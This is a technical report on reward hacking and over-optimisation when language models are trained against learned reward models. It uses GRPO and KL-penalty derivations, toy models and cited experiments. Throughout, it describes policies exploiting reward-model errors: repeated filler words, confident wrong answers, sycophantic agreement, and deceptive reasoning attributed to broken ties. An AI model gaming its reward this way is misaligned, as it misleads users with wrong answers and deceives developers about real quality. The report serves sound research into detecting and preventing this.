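# Reward hacking when a learned reward is used without an outcome signal

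## Learned rewards, outcome rewards and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a program makes attempts, receives a number called the reward for each one, and changes so that later attempts score higher. Developers apply it to language models after the models have learned to predict text and, usually, to follow instructions. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

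The two main kinds of reward for language models are learned rewards and outcome rewards. A learned reward is the score that a second trained model, the reward model, gives an answer. An outcome reward comes from checking the result, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a program's tests. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a shift in the field from reward models towards such checks, which allow much longer training. Reward models are still used for tasks like counselling and fiction, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Any reward only approximates what the developer wants, and a learned reward is usually the less accurate of the two. Training on a learned reward alone has improved some models and damaged others.

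### One problem through training

Take a school problem from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator minus 7. What is the numerator? (It is 14.)

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy writes a whole group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in DeepSeek's own run. Each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the method turns the rewards into advantages:

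$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the group has four answers, one of them reaches 14, and a check gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the right answer more likely and every token in the others less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change. Then the policy moves on to the next question. Some versions, including the one Baldo and colleagues use, subtract the mean and skip the division.

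If a reward model replaces the check, it might give 2.1 to the right answer, 2.6 to a fluent wrong one, and 0.4 and 0.1 to the other two. The advantages become +0.75, +1.21, −0.84 and −1.12, so GRPO reinforces the fluent wrong answer most strongly. It can't detect the error because the scores are its only information about quality.

A reward model can make mistakes and still push a policy in the right direction on average. The original GRPO run, in *DeepSeekMath*, used a learned reward, and accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. Reward hacking starts when the policy finds a type of mistake it can exploit repeatedly.

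### How a reward model learns its scores

The usual training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one a person preferred. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single number, and fit it with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ for prompt $x$:

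$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the predicted probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other answer's. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. A score of 2.6 therefore means little by itself. Such a constant doesn't affect GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean cancels it.

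The reward model's loss has no term for whether an answer is true. If people tended to pick the longer or more confident answer in the training pairs, the model will score long or confident answers higher, even when they are wrong. Typical exploits, according to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, include verbose, confident-sounding answers and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution as well as its end. Lightman and colleagues trained one on about 800,000 human labels, which marked individual steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The model predicts the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77, and changing one of them to 0.10 lowers it to 0.08. When this model chose among many sampled solutions, it picked one with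 the correct final answer on 78.2% of test problems, more than a reward model that the same team had trained on final answers. They did not train a policy against the process reward model, so the result shows how well it ranks ordinary solutions but gives little evidence of how reliable its scores would be once a policy is trained to raise them.

A verifier is the program or model that performs the outcome check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for mathematics that extracts the final answer, simplifies it, and returns 1 if it is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. The term can mislead because *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, used it for a trained model that predicts whether a solution is correct. Later writers often call such a model an outcome reward model.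 It is still a learned reward, because during training it predicts whether a solution is correct instead of checking it.

### What each signal lacks

Tao and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 750 answers to 250 mathematics problems. The two rule-based checkers below compare each answer with the reference answer. For the reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, an answer counts as accepted when its score reaches a threshold.

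| Scorer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Better rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The team picked these problems because their answers are hard to check automatically, so the checkers presumably reject fewer correct answers on ordinary problems. The pattern matters more than the exact figures. Rejecting a correct answer deprives the policy of a good example and may push it towards formats the checker can parse. Accepting a wrong answer is worse because the policy will produce more like it.

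Outcome rewards also have gaps. *VeriGate* (2026) calls them difficult to hack, provided the verifier is trustworthy. Lightman and colleagues note that a check of the final answer also passes solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning.

The bigger practical complaint is that outcome rewards are sparse. If all four answers to the fraction problem are wrong, every reward is 0 and equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all four are right. Some recipes, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), keep only groups of answers with at least one right and one wrong.

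Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* how much this can limit learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Before training, the model solved it in 3.9% of samples. A 0-or-1 reward raised that to only 10.2%, while a dense reward, in which a judge model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, raised it to 92.2%. But the judge worked from the known solution to that problem, and an ordinary process reward model has no such solution to work from.

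Clay and colleagues also ran a version of the model they had first trained away from the right answer. It never solved the problem under either reward, yet its average partial credit rose to about 0.6. They interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps, which seems fair.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Theorists call the score that training maximises the proxy reward, and the goal behind it the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate the difference with a cleaning robot. The owner values three clean rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Formally, a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

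$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the average reward that a policy earns. This definition concerns what could happen. A pair of rewards can be hackable even if no training run ever goes wrong.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward rises from 50 to 60 and then falls to 55 has not hacked the reward. Most work on language models uses the term more loosely, for any behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the true goal.

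When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on a reward model for short stories, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward-model score kept rising, while the score on an outside writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. In their counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Such patterns are hard to spot in any single answer, partly because one reply that begins with "Okay" is harmless.

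Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, connect it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can earn high reward-model scores even on new prompts, and as Lambert explains, the problem is the score itself. Reward hacking can begin before over-optimisation, while real improvements still outweigh the damage. Detecting either requires a measurement from outside the reward, such as a benchmark, human ratings, or a second model that stands in for the true reward.

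### The KL penalty

The usual brake is a penalty on how far the policy moves from a fixed reference model, normally the model it started as. The measure of distance is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over answers that the policy itself writes. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

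where $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. A reward model is more likely to misjudge such unusual answers, so staying close to the reference is a reasonable precaution.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives the policy that would maximise this objective. For any one prompt, it satisfies

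$$\pi^*(y) \propto e^{\,r(y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. With $\beta = 1$, a one-point lead in reward over another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the ratio by about 22,000, so the old probabilities do little to limit the shift toward high-reward answers.

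Tests of the penalty have been rather disappointing. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true reward at a given distance from the initial policy. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a Llama-3.1-8B policy hacked a learned judge built on Qwen3-14B in much the same way at every penalty weight tested, from 0 to 0.1.

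Many developers leave out the penalty when the reward is an outcome check. Lambert lists the GLM-5 and Kimi models among recent examples, and says one reason for the penalty's smaller role is that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation.

### Three meanings of "model-dependent"

When researchers say a reward's effect depends on the model, they can mean three different things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

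Reward models built on different base models can disagree about which of two answers is better, even if they learned from the same preference pairs. Scoring a fixed set of answers is enough to show this, without training a policy. Reward models can differ even when their base models share an architecture. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, all the reward models used the GPT-3 architecture, but larger ones, or those with more training data, led to better true reward.

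A reward model can also give different scores to two equivalent, correct solutions because they differ in wording, layout or style of reasoning. Since each policy writes in its own style, a reward model that works well for one policy can work poorly for another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models become less reliable when the format of the reasoning, the subject or the difficulty changes.

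Finally, the same reward can have different effects on different policies, even when the reward is exactly right. Clay and colleagues rewarded several models for producing a particular film quotation, which a program can check perfectly. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% after. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, never produced it in 10,000 samples, so it never earned a reward and never learned. They also tried random rewards on narrow sets of 100 prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got better at mathematics, while an OLMo 3 model's score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%.

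Studies of such contrasts mostly compare model families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, though papers sometimes describe the differences as architectural. An architecture is the design of the network, meaning its layers, their sizes and the connections between them. A family is one developer's line of models, with its own pretraining data and training recipe. Swapping a Qwen model for a Llama model changes the architecture, the data and the recipe at once, and often the number of parameters too.

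In the AIME experiment, prior tuning alone led to large differences in results. Clay and colleagues started from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same architecture and pretraining. They had tuned the first towards the right answer, left the second alone and tuned the third away from the right answer. After training on the same 0-or-1 reward, the three versions solved the problem in 85.9%, 10.2% and 0% of samples, respectively. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train different designs at the same size, on the same data and with the same tuning, because comparisons between released models cannot separate architecture from these other factors.

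## Why theory predicts that one learned reward can help one model and harm another

The optimal policy for training with a KL penalty has an exact formula, which includes the starting policy. This dependence is enough to explain how the same reward model can improve one language model and damage another. It also helps show what an outcome check can repair.

### The optimum contains the starting policy

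Write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy and $J(\pi)$ for the objective from the first section, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\pi_0$. For a single prompt, the optimum given there is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof starts by taking logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this in place of $r(y)$ in the objective, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel:

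$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't contain $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. This proof follows *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026). *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen, which language-model researchers later largely rediscovered.

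$Z$ is the average of the factors $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the answers that the starting policy writes. An answer becomes more common only if its factor is above that average. The reward model fixes an answer's factor, but the average depends on what else the policy writes. So the same correct answer, with the same score, can gain probability in one model and lose it in another.

### Two models and one reward model

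Suppose a prompt has three kinds of answers: correct ones, ordinary wrong ones, and exploits, which are wrong answers in a form that the reward model badly overrates. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3, respectively. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the average true reward is the accuracy.

Models A and B both start with 50% correct answers. Model A writes an exploit once in a thousand answers (49.9% wrong, 0.1% exploits), and model B once in ten (40% wrong, 10% exploits). At $\beta = 1$ the factors are 2.72 for a correct answer, 1 for a wrong one and 20.1 for an exploit. The accuracies at the optimum are then

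$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5 \times 2.72}{0.5 \times 2.72 + 0.499 + 0.001 \times 20.1} = \frac{1.36}{1.88} \approx 72\%$$

$$\text{B: } \frac{0.5 \times 2.72}{0.5 \times 2.72 + 0.4 + 0.1 \times 20.1} = \frac{1.36}{3.77} \approx 36\%$$

The top line is the same for both models. Correct answers have a factor above the average in model A, where the average is 1.88, but not in model B, where it is 3.77. The average learned reward rises from 0.50 to 0.76 for A and from 0.80 to 1.96 for B, so a developer who watched only the learned reward would conclude that B had improved far more than A.

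A weak enough penalty harms model A too. At $\beta = 0.25$ its accuracy falls to about 14%, because 85% of its answers are now exploits. As $\beta$ shrinks from a large value, A's accuracy climbs to a peak of 81% near $\beta = 0.54$, falls back to 50% near 0.32, and keeps falling. B's accuracy never gets past 51%, and it drops below its starting level once $\beta$ is less than about 2.2. This reward model therefore helps A and harms B for every $\beta$ between 0.32 and 2.2. With a stronger penalty it helps both (B only barely), and with a weaker one it harms both. The rise and fall in A's accuracy has the same shape as the over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

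An outcome check can be added to the reward in several ways. The table shows the accuracy at the optimum for two of them and for the learned score alone.

| Reward | A, β = 1 | B, β = 1 | A, β = 0.25 | B, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone | 72.4% | 36.1% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| Learned score, plus 1 if correct | 87.7% | 60.5% | 90.1% | 8.4% |
| Learned score if correct, otherwise 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

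Adding 1 for a correct answer raises its total to 2, which helps both models at $\beta = 1$. But an exploit still earns 3, and as $\beta$ shrinks, the policy puts more of its probability on the answer with the highest total. At $\beta = 0.25$, model B gives a correct answer only 8% of the time. A bonus of 3 would raise this to 99.6%, because a correct answer would then earn 4. To choose that bonus, however, the developer must know how much the reward model can overrate a bad answer, which is hard to know before training a policy against it.

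Counting the learned score only when the answer is correct leaves rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The exploit has lost its advantage, and the two models end up with the same accuracy because they started with the same accuracy. Dymetman gives the general formula for a reward of 1 or 0. If a share $p$ of the starting answers is correct, the share at the optimum is

$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}$$

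This is always larger than $p$ (unless $p$ is 0 or 1), so accuracy can only go up under this reward, but by how much depends on the model. At $\beta = 1$, a model that starts at 10% correct reaches 23%, while one that starts at 50% reaches 73%. To reach 90%, the first model would need a $\beta$ of about 0.23 and the second about 0.45. Dymetman therefore warns that using one $\beta$ for several base models confounds the strength of the training with the strength of the model.

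The multiplication is sensitive to where zero falls on the score scale. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no natural zero, so it could just as well have produced scores of −1, −2 and 1. That shift changes nothing when the learned score is used alone, but in the gated version a correct answer now earns −1 and every other answer 0, and accuracy at $\beta = 1$ falls from 50% to 27%. The scores therefore have to be put on a positive scale before multiplying. Later experiments test several such formulas on real models.

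These figures assume a perfect outcome check. If the exploit also passed the check, it would keep its 3 points in the gated version, and the results would match the first row.

The closed form also describes an end point that real training may never reach. A GRPO group of 64 answers contains at least one exploit about 6% of the time for model A and 99.9% of the time for model B, so early in training A will mostly learn from correct and wrong answers. The starting policy therefore matters even more than the closed form suggests, at least in a short run.

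A real network also can't adjust each answer's probability separately, so even a perfect reward can produce a much narrower policy than the formula describes. Dymetman shows this with three-token sequences over a three-token vocabulary, where the check accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match. The exact optimum would keep all nine valid sequences in their original proportions. But the trained policy conditioned each token only on the previous one, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it assigned 97% probability to a single sequence.

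### Nearly every proxy is hackable

The reward model in the worked example has one glaring error, but Skalse and colleagues proved that even a slightly wrong reward model is, in a strict sense, unsafe. A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. Their theorem assumes a finite set of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also assumes that the policies under consideration include an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities can change slightly in any direction. Under those conditions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and therefore ranks all policies equally.

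The argument relies on a policy's average reward being linear in its probabilities. For a single prompt, the average is $J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)$, so policies with equal average reward lie on parallel flat surfaces in the space of probabilities. Two different rewards give two families of surfaces. Unless the two families are parallel to each other, moving the probabilities in some direction raises one average reward and lowers the other.

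A much better reward model than the one above might score correct answers 1, wrong answers 0 and exploits 0.1. Under this model, a policy that gives 50% correct answers, 40% wrong ones and 10% exploits earns a proxy reward of 0.510. A policy that gives 49%, 30% and 21% earns 0.511, although its accuracy is one percentage point lower. Any positive score for exploits can let a less accurate policy earn a higher reward in this way.

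Skalse and colleagues also checked whether the theorem holds for only the policies that already do well on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. It does, because both sets still contain an open set. But for a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. For example, if their cleaning robot chooses which rooms to clean without randomness, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable for an owner who values all three equally.

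The theorem is correct and broad, but it proves only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition also counts harmless cases, such as complex behaviour with a high true reward that training on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Two other gaps matter more here. The theorem doesn't take the starting policy into account, so it can't explain why the same learned reward would affect model A and model B differently. It also applies to outcome rewards as much as to learned ones, since a check of the final answer is hackable if the developer also cares about the reasoning.

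The definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* depends on the starting policy. It compares the final true reward with the initial one, and it requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. In the worked example, the correlation between the learned score and correctness is 0.98 over model A's answers and 0.23 over model B's. By this definition, B has hacked the reward at $\beta = 1$ and A has not. But the high correlation does not prevent A from hacking the reward at $\beta = 0.25$.

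### A small average error can hide a harmful optimum

Developers usually test a reward model on a sample of answers, but *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) shows that a reward model can have a low training error and still lead to a policy with high regret. Such a policy falls far short of the best achievable true reward.

A case small enough to check by hand comes from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. The starting policy writes good outputs almost always and bad ones with a small probability $\epsilon$. The true reward is 0 for good and −1 for bad. The learned reward is 0 for good and $\gamma$ for bad, where $\gamma$ is positive. The mean squared error on the starting policy's outputs is $\epsilon(1+\gamma)^2$, and the share of bad outputs at the optimum is

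$$\frac{\epsilon\, e^{\gamma/\beta}}{1 - \epsilon + \epsilon\, e^{\gamma/\beta}}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, the error is only 0.004. The bad outputs remain rare at $\beta = 1$, at 0.3%, but make up 96% at $\beta = 0.1$.

The argument works because the average error shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$, while the factor $e^{\gamma/\beta}$ grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. In this example, bad outputs reach half of the total at $\beta \approx 0.145$. If they were a thousand times rarer to begin with, the error would be a thousand times smaller, but they would still reach half at $\beta \approx 0.072$. An error that small is very hard to detect in testing, and halving the penalty cancels the extra safety gained from making bad outputs rarer.

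Dandapanthula and colleagues repeated the calculation with probabilities from a real model. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had voiced a wrong belief, and it could give only the right answer or the user's. The learned reward came from a judge, which was the same model prompted to reward agreement. The error rate rose from 3.1% in the starting model to 37.7% at the optimum for $\beta = 0.25$. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the penalty weight, so their value is 4.) Correcting the judge with 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model left the error above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and the judge needed little correction on them. The team had deliberately made the judge sycophantic, and they computed the optimum instead of training towards it. The experiment therefore shows that the mechanism works at realistic probabilities, but not how often ordinary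 reward models have such a flaw.

They also prove a more hopeful bound. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the learned one, and $\rho$ the distribution of the answers on which people have checked $r$. With regret measured on the full objective, including the KL penalty, and with this report's $\beta$,

$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\; \text{Var}_{\rho}(h - r)$$

Here $\pi_h$ and $\pi_r$ are the optimal policies for the two rewards, and $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy on the path between them makes an answer more common than it is in $\rho$. In the small worked example at $\beta = 0.1$, with the starting policy's outputs as the checked sample, $C$ is about 960. A low error therefore guarantees low regret if the checked answers cover what the trained policy will write. The effect of a learned reward also depends on the model for this reason, because a sample of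 one model's answers may cover that model's likely exploits but miss another's entirely.

How much data would be enough? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, bound the gain in true reward that $M$ preference comparisons can support when the KL divergence stays within a budget $K$:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

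The true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best answer among those compared. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. With $p = 0.01$, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the reward the policy can reach by only 37%. Moving further from the starting policy than the data support then brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

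The independence assumption is strong. It means that a comparison gives no information about similar answers, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises to them. I would read the formula as a guide to how slowly extra data help, not as a limit for any particular reward model.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

The results so far concern where training ends, while *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how fast it gets there. The paper focuses on reward variance, which is the variance of the learned scores over the current policy's answers to a prompt. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on how often the model puts two answers in the right order, whereas variance depends on how far apart their scores are. In the worked example, a reward model that scored every correct answer 0.501 and every wrong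 one 0.500 would have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

Their first theorem covers any policy that, like a language model, uses the softmax function to turn numerical scores into next-token probabilities. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. Earlier work had shown that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, vanishes when the variance does, but had not ruled out that it would quickly recover during training. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the gradient stays small for a long time.

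A second theorem shows that which reward model works better can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose the fraction problem from the first section has two excellent answers, one by algebra and one by trial and error. One reward model gives a high score to the algebraic answer and the same low score to everything else. Another does this for the trial-and-error answer. A policy that sometimes writes the algebraic answer, but almost never the other, learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The order is reversed for a policy with the opposite tendencies, so no single ranking of the reward models is right for both policies. Razin and colleagues give both policies the same average true reward at the start, so a difference in initial performance can't explain the result.

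This proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and a policy with a separate parameter for every answer. The team tested the conclusions on ordinary models, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained Pythia-2.8B on six reward models. One that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11 raised the true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked about two thirds of the policy's own answers correctly and had variances around 0.6. Across the six, the true-reward gain after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Its correlation with an average of the two was highest, at 0.94. In further runs with public reward models, the best reward model differed between starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families.

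The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from only six reward models, one of which was built to illustrate the point. Razin and colleagues give the same caution about accuracy and note that longer training on an imperfect reward can still lead to reward hacking.

The more basic limit is that variance predicts how fast a model learns from a reward, but not whether the model improves. In the worked example, the learned score has a variance of 0.26 over model A's answers and 0.76 over model B's. By this measure the reward model is a better teacher for B than for A, but B learns the exploit from it. Low variance can explain why a reward does little for a model, but explaining damage also requires knowing which answers get high scores.

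### Ties and sudden jumps

The last of the four results concerns small changes in the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyzes the policy that is exactly optimal for a reward, at first with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It models text generation as a decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The optimal policy changes smoothly with the reward if each state has a single best action that stays best for all nearby rewards, but it can change abruptly if two or more actions tie for best.

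The proof adds a tiny bonus to one of the tied actions. That action is now the only optimal one, however small the bonus, so a policy that had chosen another must switch to stay optimal. A policy that had divided its probability equally among $m$ tied actions must move $(m-1)/m$ of it to the favoured action. With two tied actions, that is half, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.000001.

Ties are easy to find in reasoning tasks. Two solutions to the fraction problem may both reach 14, one by sound steps and the other by a guess with an invented justification. An outcome check gives each a reward of 1. If a learned reward adds 0.001 for the more confident-sounding text, and the invented justification sounds more confident, the exact optimum is to produce the guessed solution every time.

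The KL penalty makes the policy change gradually with the reward instead of abruptly. If the starting policy writes the two solutions equally often, the closed form shows that a bonus of 0.001 for one of them changes the 50–50 split to 50.2–49.8 at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 73–27 at $\beta = 0.001$. The change looks like a jump only at still smaller values of $\beta$. Xu proves a similar result for an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. With an entropy bonus of weight $\alpha$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ for later rewards, changing the reward by at most $\delta$ moves at most $\delta / (2\alpha(1-\gamma))$ of the probability in any state.

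Xu interprets several reported failures, including deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions, as jumps of this kind. This is plausible, but I don't think it tests the theory, because almost any abrupt change in behaviour could count as a broken tie after the fact, and the theorem doesn't predict which tie will break or when. Training also moves in small steps from a particular starting point and usually stops well before the exact optimum.

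The theorem doesn't favour outcome rewards either. A check that returns only 1 or 0 routinely produces exact ties, which are rare among the finely graded scores of a reward model. Dymetman points out that, with no KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly scores equally well on such a check, whether it can produce one solution or a thousand. Adding a small learned reward to the check then determines which of these policies scores highest, which can help or harm the model.

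GRPO can turn such a small reward into a large update because it divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If all four answers in a group are correct and two of them earn the extra 0.001, the rewards are 1.001, 1.001, 1 and 1. The standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a bonus of 1,000. Versions of GRPO that skip this division keep the update proportional to the bonus.

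## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward, which for open-ended tasks means asking people. Plotting a single curve takes many measurements, each with many human labels, so early evidence was mostly anecdotal. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. Many later experiments follow their design.

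### How the design works

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on training language models with human feedback. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 such pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and also scored its answers with the gold model, but the policy never received the gold score. The team shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

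The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the starting policy, without training it, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on $n$, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO simplifies.

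One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one ranked highest by the proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on single prompts are erratic, though, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

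### The formulas and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The team fitted a separate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. (This $\beta$ is not the penalty weight from the earlier sections.) They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near the start of training.

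Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The paper shows its coefficients only as points on a graph, so the examples below use round numbers, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

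| | Best-of-n | Example | Reinforcement learning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | 2.0 | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta^2$ | 4.0 | $e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}$ | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | 1.0 | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ | 0.90 |
| KL divergence where the whole gain is gone | $\alpha^2/\beta^2$ | 16 | $e^{2\alpha/\beta}$ | 148 |

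(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

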